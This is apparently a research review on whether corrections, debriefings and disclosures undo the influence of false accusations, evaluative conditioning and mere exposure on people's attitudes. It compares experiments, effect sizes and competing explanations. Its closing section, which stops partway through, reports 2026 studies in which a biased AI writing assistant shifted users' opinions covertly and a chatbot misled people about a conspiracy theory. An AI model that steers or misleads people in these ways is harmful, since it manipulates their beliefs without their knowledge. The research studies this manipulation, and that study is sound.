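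Forgetting does not seem to explain this. When Cohen and colleagues counted only candidates whose posts a participant later recognized correctly, the immediate differences were still 0.33 and 0.41. But people can remember a refutation without believing it. Participants in the election task also knew little about the two candidates they chose between, so even a slight doubt could have decided the choice.

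The effect on immediate ratings was larger among younger people, people who trusted their intuition more, and people who knew less about digital media. The effect did not differ between Republicans and Democrats, although Republicans were worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

### An ordinary man called John

Mickelberg and colleagues found much less persistence when the accused was not a politician. In each of three experiments, about 300 Americans read 27 statements about a man called John. Most were dull, such as one saying he liked singing in the car, but one described him doing something bad. Some participants later read a retraction of that statement. A control group read a neutral statement instead of the accusation. Every group also read a detail that fitted the accusation, such as John and his wife taking his dog to the vet for a head injury. Participants then rated how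 likable John was on a seven-point scale and answered questions that tested whether they still relied on the accusation.

| Accusation | Fall in likability without retraction | Fall remaining after retraction | Share retained, likability | Share retained, reliance on the accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 | 20% | 6% |
| Kicked his dog in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 | 21% | 12% |
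| Cut down his neighbors' tree | 0.69 | −0.08 | −12% | 1% |

Only the remaining effects of the dog story were statistically significant, so Mickelberg and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. One experiment found continued influence, but in the other two, participants fully discounted the accusation. They suggest that cruelty to a dog might reveal more about a person's character, or that the true effect might be very small.

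The evidence supports the second suggestion, because the retraction left a fifth of the effect in both the affair and the dog experiments. Kicking the dog had lowered John's likability twice as much as the affair had, so the remaining fifth was large enough to detect. The margin of error for the tree result is just wide enough to include a remaining fifth too. When Mickelberg and colleagues pooled the three experiments, the estimated effect on likability was −0.13 in standardized units, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.09. The interval includes zero, but their tests could not establish that the effect was negligible.

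Across the three experiments combined, about 13% of the effect on likability remained, compared with 6% of the effect on reliance on the accusation. We would expect a difference in this direction if attitudes are harder to correct than beliefs, but it could easily be due to chance. Most of the damage to John's reputation disappeared. An earlier experiment by Ecker and Rodricks found no remaining effect after a claim that a student had slapped his girlfriend was retracted.

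### Retracted praise

In the first experiment by Cobb and colleagues, students who read false praise of a politician and then a correction felt colder toward him than the control group did. Some of the 253 students read that Michael Davis, an invented state senator, had sponsored a bill to pay students' college costs. Those who saw no correction rated their feelings toward him at 7.1 on average on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.6 in the control group. Students who then read that the newspaper had confused him with another senator, Harold Davis, gave Michael an average of 5.8. The share of the original effect retained is −0.8/0.5, or −1.6.

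Cobb and colleagues report similar punishment in all three of their experiments, even though the newspaper made the mistake in the story. They propose that people try to subtract the influence they think a false claim had on them. In their account, people subtract too much after false praise because they overestimate its influence, and too little after a false accusation because they underestimate its influence.

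However, the first experiment's result has a simpler explanation. The correction told students that Harold had sponsored the popular bill, which might have made Michael look worse by comparison. Harold's ratings had similarly fallen from 6.6 to 6.0 among students who thought the bill was Michael's.

Research on other topics has found the same asymmetry. *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter*, a dissertation accepted at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in June 2026, reports that negative claims about COVID-19 stayed persuasive after correction. When positive claims were corrected, people's attitudes became less favorable than they had been before reading the claims. In the dissertation's political experiments, correcting a false claim afterward worked better than warning people beforehand, contrary to the earlier memory research that Greenspan and Loftus reviewed. Negative claims were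 again the hardest to correct.

The dissertation also found that corrections, particularly ones with strong explanations, reduced belief in a claim more than they reduced the negative attitudes it had caused. It concludes that research measuring only belief has probably overestimated how well corrections work.

### Which explanation fits best?

Sherman and Kim favor the view that the brain records whether something is good or bad separately from the facts about it, so new facts need not change the record. Their best evidence is a 1985 study of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory. The patients saw photographs of men described as good or bad, and 20 days later they still liked the "good" men more, although they remembered none of the descriptions. This shows that a feeling can persist after its basis is forgotten, but not that it resists a correction the person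 has understood. The theory also does not readily explain why retracted praise backfires or why John recovered so well.

Suspicion that an accusation had some basis, or that the accused had done something else, fits the political results better. Opponents of a politician have more reason to suspect the worst, and a refutation in a social media post may not convince everyone. But suspicion can't explain why students preferred a Chinese character after checking its meaning in a book, or why Valins's students preferred certain women after learning that the heartbeats were fake. It also explains Bullock's result poorly, because he told participants that he had invented the candidate's positions.

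The remaining possibility is that people keep the conclusions they drew from a claim before it was corrected, as in the example of the greedy mayor. The Amsterdam dissertation favors this explanation. *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) develops it in two preregistered experiments on what people spontaneously infer from misinformation, such as how its subject tends to behave. The dissertation reports that corrections change these inferences less easily than they change belief in the original claim, probably because corrections rarely mention the inferences.

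This explanation best fits attitudes toward people. It can account for the difference between John and the politicians if an inference survives when something else supports it. The visit to the vet fitted the accusation against John, but people in a pilot test thought the visit alone was unlikely to mean he had kicked the dog. After reading the retraction, participants therefore had little other reason to think he was cruel. Many people already distrust politicians, and that distrust can help someone who concludes that a candidate is corrupt to keep believing it. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the difference and propose testing it by giving the accused person a social category, such as an occupation.

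The evidence is not decisive, because dislike could also cause the inferences. Readers may call the mayor greedy because they already dislike her. The success of Sherman and Kim's opposite meanings doesn't settle the matter either. If a newspaper reported that the mayor had refused the bribe and called the police, the report would contradict the inference that she is greedy, but it would also give readers a new reason to like her. Both theories therefore predict that her rating would recover.

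## Does a liking created by pairing survive being told about the pairing?

Advertisers often influence people without claiming anything. When they show a brand of bottled water beside a mountain lake, for example, some viewers come to like the brand a little more. Psychologists call this *evaluative conditioning*, a change in how much people like one thing caused by presenting it together with another that they already like or dislike. Unlike a newspaper that has falsely accused a mayor, the advertiser has no claim to withdraw.

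In a typical experiment, researchers take items that people have no feelings about, such as the logos of unfamiliar water brands, and randomly assign each one to pleasant or unpleasant photographs. Participants see each logo several times, for a few seconds at a time, with photographs of the assigned kind. They then rate the logos, and many experimenters add an indirect measure of liking. Because the logos were assigned at random, the difference in average rating between the two sets measures the effect of the photographs.

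Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, combined 214 studies and found that pairing changed liking by an average of 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.47 to 0.58). The effect was larger on ratings than on indirect measures, and larger among people who knew which items had appeared together. A later meta-analysis, *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025), concludes that pairing is "minimally efficient" as a way to change people's attitudes and behavior. It also reports larger effects on immediate measures than on delayed ones, so in a delayed test, ordinary fading could be mistaken for an effect of telling people about the pairing.

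### What is there to retract?

When people like a brand because it was paired with a pleasant photograph, an experimenter can tell them only that she picked the photograph at random, or that she showed it to make them like the brand. She has no false claim to withdraw, just as she has none when people like a brand name from seeing it often.

Some people, however, may take the pairing as evidence. The psychologist Mandy Hütter and the marketing researcher Steven Sweldens told their participants that high-quality marketing with very positive images can indicate a high-quality product, according to *Transparent Reporting and Explanation of Deviations from the Preregistrations*, a supplement to their 2025 article. A viewer who reasons this way forms a belief about the water's quality, and she loses her grounds for it when she learns that an experimenter chose the images at random.

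Psychologists disagree about whether most conditioned liking depends on beliefs of this kind. In *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model*, Gawronski and Bodenhausen (2018) defend a theory in which it need not. In their theory, seeing two things together can create a mental link between them, so that the logo later brings the pleasant feeling to mind. The link carries no information about how the two things are related or whether they belong together. A public-health campaign that shows sunscreen next to pictures of skin cancer could therefore make people dislike sunscreen, even if they understand that it protects them. People can also form beliefs about what they see, and they rely on those more when they state an opinion.

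De Houwer (2018) argues instead in *Propositional Models of Evaluative Conditioning* that pairing changes liking only through beliefs about how things are related. Unlike a link, a belief can be true or false, and the person who holds it can find out which.

The accounts seem to predict different effects of disclosure. If a mental link between the logo and what it was paired with produces the liking, people who learn that the pairing was arbitrary will still have the reaction, but they can discount it when they rate the logo. Their ratings should return to where they were before the pairing, but their response times should not. If a belief produces the liking, both measures should return to where they were once people give up the belief.

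In practice, the belief account is harder to refute than this. The disclosure undermines only the inference from "this logo appeared with pleasant pictures", which is still true, to "this is a good brand". People also often keep beliefs after a debriefing, as the firefighter experiments showed, so a liking that survives on both measures doesn't refute the account. Even a liking that survives only on the indirect measure is compatible with the account if the old belief comes to mind faster than the reason for rejecting it.

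### When people learn that the information was false

Kurt Peters and Bertram Gawronski tested whether people form mental links from information they know is false. *Carving Cognition at its Joints* (Peters, 2011) describes three experiments in which students saw photographs of four men with descriptions of good or bad behavior, such as lending money to a friend in trouble or cheating at poker. In the first two experiments, with 28 and 45 students, most descriptions of two of the men were false. The experimenters first explained that a false description implied the opposite about the man. Students then guessed whether each description was true, and the computer immediately told them whether they were right.

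If links form regardless of truth, people should still react favorably to a man shown with 15 false good deeds. Peters and Gawronski expected this result but did not find it. Students preferred the man with mostly false bad deeds to the man with mostly false good ones, both in their ratings and on two indirect measures. The test was imperfect because the man with 15 false good deeds also had five true bad ones.

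The third experiment removed that problem by pairing each man with five descriptions that were all good or all bad, and all true or all false. Of the 189 students in the analysis, 103 learned three seconds after each description appeared whether it was true. The other 86 learned which men's descriptions were false only after watching the whole two-and-a-half-minute slideshow. The indirect measure was the one described earlier, in which people classify a word as good or bad after seeing a picture.

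The effect sizes in the table are calculated from Peters's test statistics. Each is the gap between students' liking for the man described favorably and their liking for the man described unfavorably, in standard deviations of that gap. A negative figure means that students preferred the man described unfavorably.

| When students learned what was true | Measure | Descriptions true | Descriptions false |
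|---|---|---|---|
| Just after each description | Ratings | 2.59 | −2.06 |
| | Response times | 0.46 | −0.34 |
| After all the descriptions | Ratings | 1.80 | −0.86 |
| | Response times | 0.42 | About 0 |

(The 0.42 assumes that a test statistic printed as 38.88 should be 3.88, since the larger number is inconsistent with the other results.)

Students' ratings and response times both reversed when they learned immediately that a description was false. When they learned later, their ratings still reversed, but their response times showed no preference. Peters concludes that people can keep false information from shaping their automatic reactions if they reject it quickly, and that rejecting it later changes what they say more than how they react.

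The response times, however, don't show that the false descriptions still had an influence. The gap fell from 0.42 with true descriptions to about zero with false ones, so the share retained is about zero. This looks like persistence only when compared with the ratings, which reversed because students took "false" to mean that the opposite was true. The old reaction may have remained but been canceled out by an equally strong new one, as may also have happened when Sherman and Kim gave Chinese characters opposite meanings. The data can't distinguish this from complete removal of the old reaction.

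The delay also seems to have weakened the reversal on ratings, from 2.06 to 0.86, so the two measures differ less than Peters suggests. He also points out in the thesis's closing chapter that students in the immediate group received a verdict on every description, while the others received one verdict per man. The later news may therefore have had less effect because it was a blanket statement rather than because it was late.

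These students were also given claims they could reject as false, such as "Mike cheated during a poker game." The experiments are good evidence that automatic reactions are affected by whether information is true, but they don't show how people respond to something that is neither true nor false, such as a photograph of a lake.

### When people learn that they should feel the opposite

*Easier Done Than Undone* (Gregg, Seibt and Banaji, 2006) describes experiments about two invented peoples, the Niffites and the Luupites. In the third experiment, Yale students read a story in which one people massacred the other. They then completed 240 pairing trials, in which a flattering or damning adjective flashed up before a group member's name. The indirect measure was the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which they used two keys to sort group names and good or bad words. People sort faster when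 a group they like shares a key with the good words.

The experimenter then told half of the students that a programming error had given each group the other's character. She asked them to repeat the ratings and the IAT as if the groups had been reversed. She told the rest only that the computer had lost their data and asked them to repeat both tasks.

The students who heard about the error reversed their ratings, but on the IAT they still favored the people whom the story had presented as good. The test statistics imply a preference of about 0.63 standard deviations in this group and 0.85 in the group that heard about lost data. The experimenters varied which people the story presented as good, so the right baseline is no preference, and about 74% of the preference remained. With only 24 students in each group, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to all. The students who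 heard about the error had also started with a weaker preference, which would make 74% an underestimate.

The fourth experiment, with 48 students in Würzburg, used only the story. Afterwards, a third of the students supposed that the two peoples had changed over time, the aggressors becoming peaceful and their victims turning to terrorism. Another third read a vivid account of this change that was longer than the original story. The rest read about local plants and animals. Ratings reversed in both groups that learned of the change. The IAT preference weakened but did not reverse after the brief supposition, and it did not weaken after the long account. This odd result may be due to chance, since each group had only 16 students. These students also had no false information to give up. The massacre still happened in the story, so a lingering aversion to the reformed aggressors isn't obviously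 a mistake.

The first two experiments raise a problem for the link account. Students who only supposed that one people was good and the other bad showed an IAT preference that did not differ significantly from that of students who completed the 240 pairings. If automatic reactions depended on links that build up through repetition, supposing shouldn't have been enough. But the belief account has to explain why a second supposition had so much less effect than the first. Gregg and colleagues compare automatic preferences to credit card debt, which is easier to acquire than to get rid of, but they don't settle on a mechanism.

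The asymmetry is not universal. Wyer, in *Easier Done than Undone… by Some of the People*, used the same materials to examine how it depends on how much thought people give the information. In Peters's experiment, by contrast, late news removed the preference on the indirect measure. Peters suggests that the longer interval in the Yale experiment gave the preference time to settle. The Yale students had also expressed their preference on both measures before they heard about the error, which may have strengthened the preference.

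### When people try to resist

Gawronski, Balas and Creighton (2014) told people before the pairings not to let the pictures affect their feelings. This reduced the pairings' effect on ratings but not on an indirect measure based on response times.

The link account predicts that difference, but the difference is hard to interpret because ratings and response times differ in many ways. Hütter and Sweldens (2018), in *Dissociating controllable and uncontrollable effects of affective stimuli on attitudes*, avoided this problem by estimating both kinds of influence from the same judgments. Before some pairings, they told participants to like whatever appeared with pleasant pictures and dislike whatever appeared with unpleasant ones. Before other pairings, they told participants to do the opposite.

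In a simplified version of their model, a person's judgment follows the instruction with probability $c$. If it doesn't, the pictures determine the judgment anyway with probability $u$, and otherwise the person guesses. The probability that she judges a brand in line with its pictures is then

$$\text{apply: } c+(1-c)u+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)(1-u)$$

$$\text{reverse: } (1-c)u+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)(1-u)$$

The difference between the two is $c$. Suppose people judge brands in line with the pictures 75% of the time when they try to apply them and 35% of the time when they try to reverse them. Then $c$ is 0.40, and the second equation gives $u$ as about 0.17. Without any uncontrolled influence, the figures would have been 70% and 30%, so that influence makes the reversal slightly less complete.

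Hütter and Sweldens found such a shortfall. Giving people more motivation or mental resources increased the controlled part, as one would expect, but did not appear to affect the uncontrolled part. Both parts predicted which products people chose and consumed.

The shortfall does not have to come from links, though. In *Evidence Suggestive of Uncontrollable Attitude Acquisition replicates in an Instruction-based Evaluative Conditioning Paradigm*, researchers found the same kind of uncontrolled effect when they described the pairings to participants instead of showing them, so participants could not have formed a link by seeing the two things together. A belief formed from a description can apparently also persist despite a person's attempt to reverse it.

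Forgetting is another possible source. Hütter and Sweldens (2025) investigated it in *How People (Fail to) Control the Influence of Affective Stimuli on Attitudes*, using logos of water brands. They told participants that people tend to like brands they see in a positive context, and that some of the images would give incorrect information about the brands. Some participants learned whether an image was correct before they saw whether it was pleasant, and others learned afterwards.

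Someone who already knows that the image is incorrect can see a lake and store the thought "bad brand", but someone who learns this later has already stored something pleasant and can only add that it was incorrect. If she then forgets the correction, she will like the brand. The model counts her liking as uncontrolled, even though she controlled it while she remembered the correction.

The supplement gives results from two of the experiments, each with about 160 people who were retested after 24 hours. Participants followed the instructions more successfully when they learned in advance which images were incorrect. In both experiments, the controlled part of the effect shrank over the day, while the uncontrolled part showed no significant decline. In one experiment, but not the other, people who learned afterwards that an image was incorrect also remembered better whether it had been pleasant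 or unpleasant. Hütter and Sweldens conclude that forgetting can inflate estimates of uncontrolled influence, but that some influence does escape control while people are watching.

The forgetting matters as much as the lack of control when people are told about a pairing. A person who learns about it afterwards has to add that information to a memory she already has. Her liking could return as she forgets the disclosure, much as people drifted back toward their original beliefs about news headlines in the month after a correction.

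### Do people already know about the pairing?

If conditioning worked without awareness, telling people which pictures had accompanied a logo would give them new information, and they could begin to correct for its effect. If conditioning works only on people who noticed the pairing, the people it affected already know which pictures had accompanied the logo.

The best-known evidence for conditioning without awareness comes from *Implicit Attitude Formation Through Classical Conditioning* (Olson and Fazio, 2001). Participants watched several hundred words and images, believing the study was about surveillance and vigilance. Among these, the researchers paired one unfamiliar item with pleasant words and images and another with unpleasant ones. In a surprise test afterwards, participants preferred the item paired with pleasant material, on a direct measure in both experiments and on an indirect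 measure in the second. The researchers excluded anyone who seemed to have noticed the pairings.

In 2021, Tal Moran and many co-authors repeated the first experiment with 1,478 adults in several laboratories. They replicated the result, with a small effect, when they excluded aware participants by the original rule, but found no effect when they used three other rules for deciding who had been aware.

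The original rule may have left in people who had noticed the pairings but didn't say so, which would explain the small effect. The stricter rules can wrongly exclude people. Someone who likes an item but remembers nothing about it may guess that it appeared with pleasant pictures, and a researcher who scores that guess as knowledge will exclude the people who were influenced without noticing the pairings. Still, the replication leaves little support for the idea that advertisers can routinely condition people who notice nothing. The larger effects that Hofmann and colleagues found among aware participants also count against it, and in some experiments people have deliberately used the pairings to decide how much they liked something.

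Moran, Nudler and Bar-Anan (2023), in *Evaluative Conditioning*, a review of the field, therefore think the most important open questions are how far people control the effect after they have noticed that two things occur together, and how much the effect matters in everyday life. The first is close to the question about disclosure, because it concerns people who already know about the pairing.

### Seeing the item alone

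A conditioned liking might also fade without any disclosure, if people saw the logo often enough without the lake. When a dog has learned to expect food after a bell, it salivates at the sound, but it stops if the bell rings repeatedly and no food follows. Psychologists call this *extinction*.

Results are mixed on whether conditioned liking survives extinction, in which people see the items alone, without what they were paired with. Baeyens and colleagues (1988) and Díaz and colleagues (2005) found that it did, whereas Lipp and colleagues (2003) found that it weakened. In the 2010 meta-analysis, the effect was smaller after extinction but had not disappeared. Gawronski, Gast and De Houwer (2015) found that extinction reduced the effect on ratings but not on an indirect measure, so people may have changed their answers more than their reactions.

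Liking could sensibly resist extinction because it doesn't have to depend on an expectation. A dog salivates at a bell because it expects food, and it learns that the expectation is wrong when no food comes. Someone can like a logo that was paired with pictures of a lake without expecting to see the lake. When she sees the logo alone, she learns that the pictures have stopped, which is no reason to think worse of the brand.

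Two other procedures work better. An experimenter can pair the logo with unpleasant pictures or change how people feel about whatever originally accompanied it. If people came to like a brand because it was shown with a smiling actor, learning that he beats his dog can make them like the brand less, even without seeing the two together again. The second procedure gives people information, as disclosure does, but this information is a reason to dislike the actor, while learning that an advertiser hired him to smile isn't much of one.

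### Learning why the pairing was there

None of these experimenters told participants after the pairings that the purpose had been to change what they liked, and then measured the liking again. Such studies seem to be rare. Researchers routinely debrief people after conditioning experiments, but they do it when they have finished measuring. Peters debriefed students after the last task, and Gregg and colleagues debriefed participants in their first experiment some weeks later, during a lecture.

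The Yale experiment with the invented programming error comes closest to testing this. Students learned that a computer program had assigned the two peoples their characters, so they knew the assignment was arbitrary. But the experimenter asked them to suppose the reverse assignment, which is more demanding than disregarding the original one. A student who had completely lost her original preference would show no preference on the IAT, and by the experiment's standard she would still have failed to reverse it.

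In another respect, people have a harder task after a disclosure than under these instructions. Participants told to reverse or resist an influence have a clear goal, and some get it before they see any pictures. Someone who learns afterwards that an experimenter tried to make her like a logo has to decide for herself whether that is a reason to like it less. She may think it isn't, particularly if she never believed anything about the water. The resistance experiments are therefore better evidence about forewarning than about debriefing.

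A direct test would be fairly simple. After seeing the logos and photographs, one group would be told nothing, a second would be told that the researchers had paired them at random, and a third would also be told that the pairing was meant to change what people like. Everyone would then rate the logos and complete an indirect measure, and repeat both a few days later. As in the firefighter experiments, comparing the gaps with and without disclosure would show what share of the effect remained. If the effect were the average size found in the 2010 meta-analysis, researchers would need roughly 230 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that disclosure had halved it. Each group would then be larger than the entire sample of any experiment by Peters or by Gregg and colleagues.

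## Does a liking created by repetition fade when people learn of the repetition?

An advertiser can make people like a brand of water more just by showing them its name often, without pairing it with a picture of a mountain lake. This is the *mere exposure effect*, in which people like something more because they have encountered it repeatedly. Disclosure reveals even less here than after conditioning, where an experimenter can at least admit that the picture was chosen arbitrarily. Here, an experimenter can tell people that they have seen the name before, that seeing it made them like it, or that somebody showed it to them for that purpose. One influential explanation of the effect predicts that telling people they have seen the name before should be enough to undo it.

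### Words, characters and faces

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) reported three experiments of the same design. In the first, 72 students looked at nonsense words such as "nansoma" and pronounced them. Each word appeared 25, 10, five, two, one or zero times. The experimenter then said that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked the students to guess, on a scale from 0 (bad) to 6 (good), what each one meant. In the second experiment, students looked at characters that resembled Chinese, without pronouncing them. In the third, they looked at yearbook photographs of men and rated how much they might like each one. Zajonc varied which items each student saw most often, so the results don't depend on some words sounding better than others.

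| Items | Average rating if never shown | Average rating after 25 exposures | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 2.56 | 3.61 | 1.05 |
| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 | 1.11 |
| Photographs of men | 2.79 | 3.61 | 0.82 |

Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two added about as much as going from five to ten. Zajonc suspected that this pattern would eventually break down. A 2017 meta-analysis of 268 exposure curves from 81 articles found that liking typically rises and then falls, at least for things people see rather than hear. This decline complicates tests of disclosure, because telling people they have seen something many times may also remind them that they are bored with it.

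The mere exposure effect is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. In *The cognitive-affective mechanisms of the mere exposure effect* (2022), Pestonji did not find the effect in the first three of seven experiments, and concluded that it depends on details of the method.

### Mistaking ease for quality

People can take in a familiar shape or word more easily than a new one, and psychologists call this ease *fluency*. According to the *misattribution account*, which Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino developed, repetition increases liking because people mistake the source of this ease. Someone who has seen a logo repeatedly notices that it is easy to process, but not that repetition made it so. When asked how much she likes it, she assumes that it feels easy to look at because it is a good logo.

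The account's prediction about disclosure follows from the last step. Suppose earlier exposures gave the logo an amount of extra ease $e$, and the person credits a share $w$ of this to the logo itself. If each unit of credited ease adds $k$ to her liking, then

$$\text{extra liking}=k\,w\,e$$

Someone who learns that she has seen the logo 25 times has another explanation for the ease, so $w$ should fall. If it falls from $w_U$ to $w_D$, the share retained is $w_D/w_U$, which is zero if she attributes all of the extra ease to the repetition. $e$ is zero for a logo she has never seen, so there is nothing to discount. The account therefore predicts that disclosure will lower people's liking for repeated items but not change their liking for new ones.

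Other explanations make different predictions. In the *hedonic fluency* account, processing something easily is pleasant in itself, so people make no mistaken inference that disclosure could correct. Zajonc proposed that new things make people slightly wary and that the wariness weakens with each harmless encounter. In a fourth experiment, he measured 14 people's arousal through the electrical conductance of their skin and found that their reactions to a nonsense word shrank as they saw it more often. If reduced wariness explains the liking, disclosure might even increase it, because learning that an item is familiar gives people another reason to feel comfortable with it.

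Good evidence shows that ease of processing affects liking. *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments* reports that people judged a picture prettier when a matching image came just before it, which made the picture easier to process without repeated exposure. But this result fits both the hedonic account and the misattribution account. Fang and two co-authors (2007) tested the two against each other, and their results favored the hedonic account.

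### When people don't notice the exposures

If people discount a feeling of ease when they can explain it, repetition should increase liking most when they don't know it has happened. Bornstein and D'Agostino (1992), in *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect*, tested this by showing people shapes and photographs up to 20 times each, for either 5 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, or 500 milliseconds. In both experiments, liking increased more for the 5-millisecond items, although people recognized them no better after many exposures than after few.

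Later experiments have not supported this. *Exposure Is Not Enough* (de Zilva, Vu and colleagues, 2013) describes three experiments by Newell and Shanks, who used exposures of 40 and 400 milliseconds. Liking increased only for the items that people had seen longest and most often, which were also the ones they recognized best.

De Zilva and colleagues point out that a longer exposure also gives people more time to process an item or get bored with it. They therefore showed every item for one second and kept some out of awareness by flashing bright patterns to the other eye. After each exposure, participants reported whether they had seen anything besides the patterns.

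In the first experiment, with 1,005 students, repetition slightly increased liking for abstract shapes that the students had noticed (0.17 standard deviations) but not for those they hadn't (0.02). This difference could be due to chance. A second experiment, using faces, also found an effect only when people were aware of what they saw. These results give little reason to think that awareness weakens the effect.

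Such experiments are only indirect evidence about disclosure, because someone who never noticed a logo differs in many ways from someone who saw it clearly, forgot it, and then learned that she had seen it.

### Telling people that they have seen the items

*On the cognitive origins of aesthetic pleasure* (Chenier, 2010) describes two more direct tests that Bornstein and D'Agostino published in 1994. Before participants rated a mixture of repeated and new items, the experimenters told some that they had seen all of the items before, told others that all of the items were new, and gave the rest no information.

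In the first experiment, the exposures were too brief to notice. People who thought all the items were old gave lower ratings to both repeated and new items. This doesn't match the prediction above, since the new items had no extra ease to discount. As Chenier suggests, participants may have thought they were supposed to find old items boring.

The second experiment used visible exposures and gave the misattribution account its best support. What the experimenters said did not affect ratings of new items. Ratings of repeated items were lowest among people who thought everything was old, higher among those who had no information, and highest among those who thought everything was new. People who thought everything was old did not like repeated items significantly more than new ones, so the disclosure seems to have removed most or all of the effect.

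Lee (1994), in *The Mere Exposure Effect*, used a very similar design and got a different result. Repeated patterns again had less of an advantage over new ones among people who thought they had seen everything before. But compared with other participants, these people liked the repeated patterns equally and the new patterns slightly more, perhaps because being told that all the patterns were familiar made the new ones seem so.

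Chenier tried to settle the disagreement without telling students about the repetition. In each round, 40 students looked at 15 similar dot patterns and then rated six test patterns from 1 to 9. One was the average of the 15 they had just seen, and another was the average of a set they hadn't seen. For half of the students, the other four were patterns they had seen, which should have made the whole test feel familiar. For the rest, the other four were new.

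| Other patterns in the test | Average of the seen set | Average of the unseen set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5.88 | 5.59 | 0.29 |
| New | 5.88 | 5.08 | 0.80 |

The share of the effect retained depends on the control. If the rating of 5.08 is the control for both groups, the share is 100%, because the students' liking for the familiar pattern hadn't changed at all. Comparing the gaps, as for the firefighter experiments, gives 0.29/0.80, or 36%, which suggests that a sense of familiarity removed most of the effect. The 100% figure is the better guide here, because an advertiser's audience would normally learn the truth about a brand they had seen without also coming to believe, wrongly, that they had seen its competitors.

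Chenier's results resemble Lee's, but his experiment is too small to support his conclusion that the misattribution account is not viable. With 20 students in each group, the 95% interval for the difference in liking for the familiar pattern runs from about −0.6 to 0.6, so the sense of familiarity could have removed most of the 0.8-point effect without him detecting it. The rise in liking for the unfamiliar pattern wasn't quite statistically significant. The students also had never seen the exact pattern he measured their liking for, only others like it.

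Chenier also offers another explanation for Bornstein and D'Agostino's second experiment. People who are unsure how to rate meaningless shapes may give higher ratings to those that seem familiar. If an experimenter says that they have seen all the shapes before, familiarity no longer helps to tell the shapes apart, so people use something else, such as complexity. He cites a 2009 experiment in which people rated repeated items higher than new ones when the two kinds were mixed together, but not when they were in separate lists. If he is right, telling people about the repetition changes how they compare the items, and they may never have made the mistake that the misattribution account describes.

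### People like what they recognize

Asking people which items they recognize also tests the account. Someone who knows she has seen a pattern can explain why it feels easy, so she should like it less than a repeated pattern she doesn't recognize. But in the earlier experiments that Chenier reviewed, people almost always liked the recognized items more.

He found the same in an experiment with 20 students. Their average liking rating for patterns they had seen was 6.29 out of 9 if they recognized them and 5.12 if they didn't. For new patterns, it was 5.67 if they wrongly thought they had seen them and 4.72 if they correctly called them new. Liking differed more by whether students thought they had seen a pattern than by whether they actually had.

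In *Memory enhances the Mere Exposure Effect*, Stafford and Grimes (2012) looked for this pattern outside the laboratory. They put ten unfamiliar brand logos in the corner of the slides for a psychology course. Over three weekly lectures, each logo appeared nine times, for about two minutes in total. Three days after the third lecture, 230 students chose between each logo and one they hadn't seen, and said which of the two they remembered. They were more likely to prefer a logo if they thought they remembered it, whether or not they were right.

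These findings count against the misattribution account but don't refute it. The experiments didn't randomly assign which items people recognized, and people probably recognize the items that the exposures made easiest to process. Recognition may therefore lower $w$ but accompany a higher $e$, so $kwe$ can still be larger for recognized items. People may also take a pleasant feeling as a sign that they have seen an item before, in which case liking would cause the apparent recognition. The findings do show that recognizing an item usually isn't enough to cancel the liking.

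### Statements that people have heard before

Repetition also affects beliefs. In the fact-checking experiment described at the start, people who had already seen false claims believed them more than people who had not. Psychologists usually explain this *truth effect* the same way they explain liking created by repetition. A statement is easier to process when people have seen or heard it before, and they take that ease as a sign that it is true.

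Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017), in *Unveiling the truth*, told some participants about the truth effect, the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer, and asked them to avoid it. The warning made the effect smaller but did not eliminate it. It told participants what mistake people tend to make, not only that some statements were repeats, so they could look for other grounds for judging a statement, such as what they already knew about the subject.

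Warning people about the repetition may weaken a liking less than a belief, since people may not think a liking needs correcting. In one experiment in Lee (2001), *The Mere Exposure Effect*, when people had seen the items more often, they corrected their cognitive judgments about them but not their liking. Lee infers that misattribution may explain the effect of repetition on cognitive judgments but not its effect on liking.

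### Exposure over weeks and months

Of the three experiments that changed what people believed about visible exposures, only Bornstein and D'Agostino's found that this lowered their liking for the repeated items. On this evidence, people who learn that they have seen something before do not reliably like it less. But people in these experiments did not learn that the repetition had increased their liking, or that anyone had intended it to. Warnings can reduce the truth effect, which suggests that learning that repetition had increased their liking might reduce it too.

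The exposures in these experiments also lasted minutes, whereas people see some brands for years. Zajonc describes a 1924 study in which Moore and Gilliland played jazz and classical records to students once a week for 25 weeks. The students came to like the classical records more, but their liking for the jazz didn't change. He also quotes a 1967 news report about a student who attended a class at Oregon State University for two months inside a large black bag. His classmates were hostile at first, then curious, and finally friendly.

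Both groups must have known about the repetition as it happened, and they still came to like what they saw or heard. But the students in the class with the bag had many other reasons to change their minds, and Zajonc thought the early music studies were poorly controlled. In those studies, students often gave their opinions aloud, and some experimenters had already stated their own.

Months of exposure also give people time to find other reasons to like something. Someone who first bought a brand of water because she knew the name may later have enjoyed drinking it on a hot day. If she then learned that the name had appealed to her because of repetition, she could discount the repetition completely and still like the water.

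## Do people revert when told afterwards that an AI system steered them?

An AI system can make arguments, choose which ones people see and adapt them to people's replies. In 2026, several research teams let an AI system steer people and then told them about it. Telling writers that their writing assistant was biased had no detectable effect on the opinions they had picked up from it. But when a chatbot misled people about a conspiracy theory and a second chatbot then rebutted the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

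### A biased writing assistant

In two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and five colleagues tested whether biased autocomplete suggestions change what people think. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 2,582 people took part, each writing a short essay on a debatable topic.

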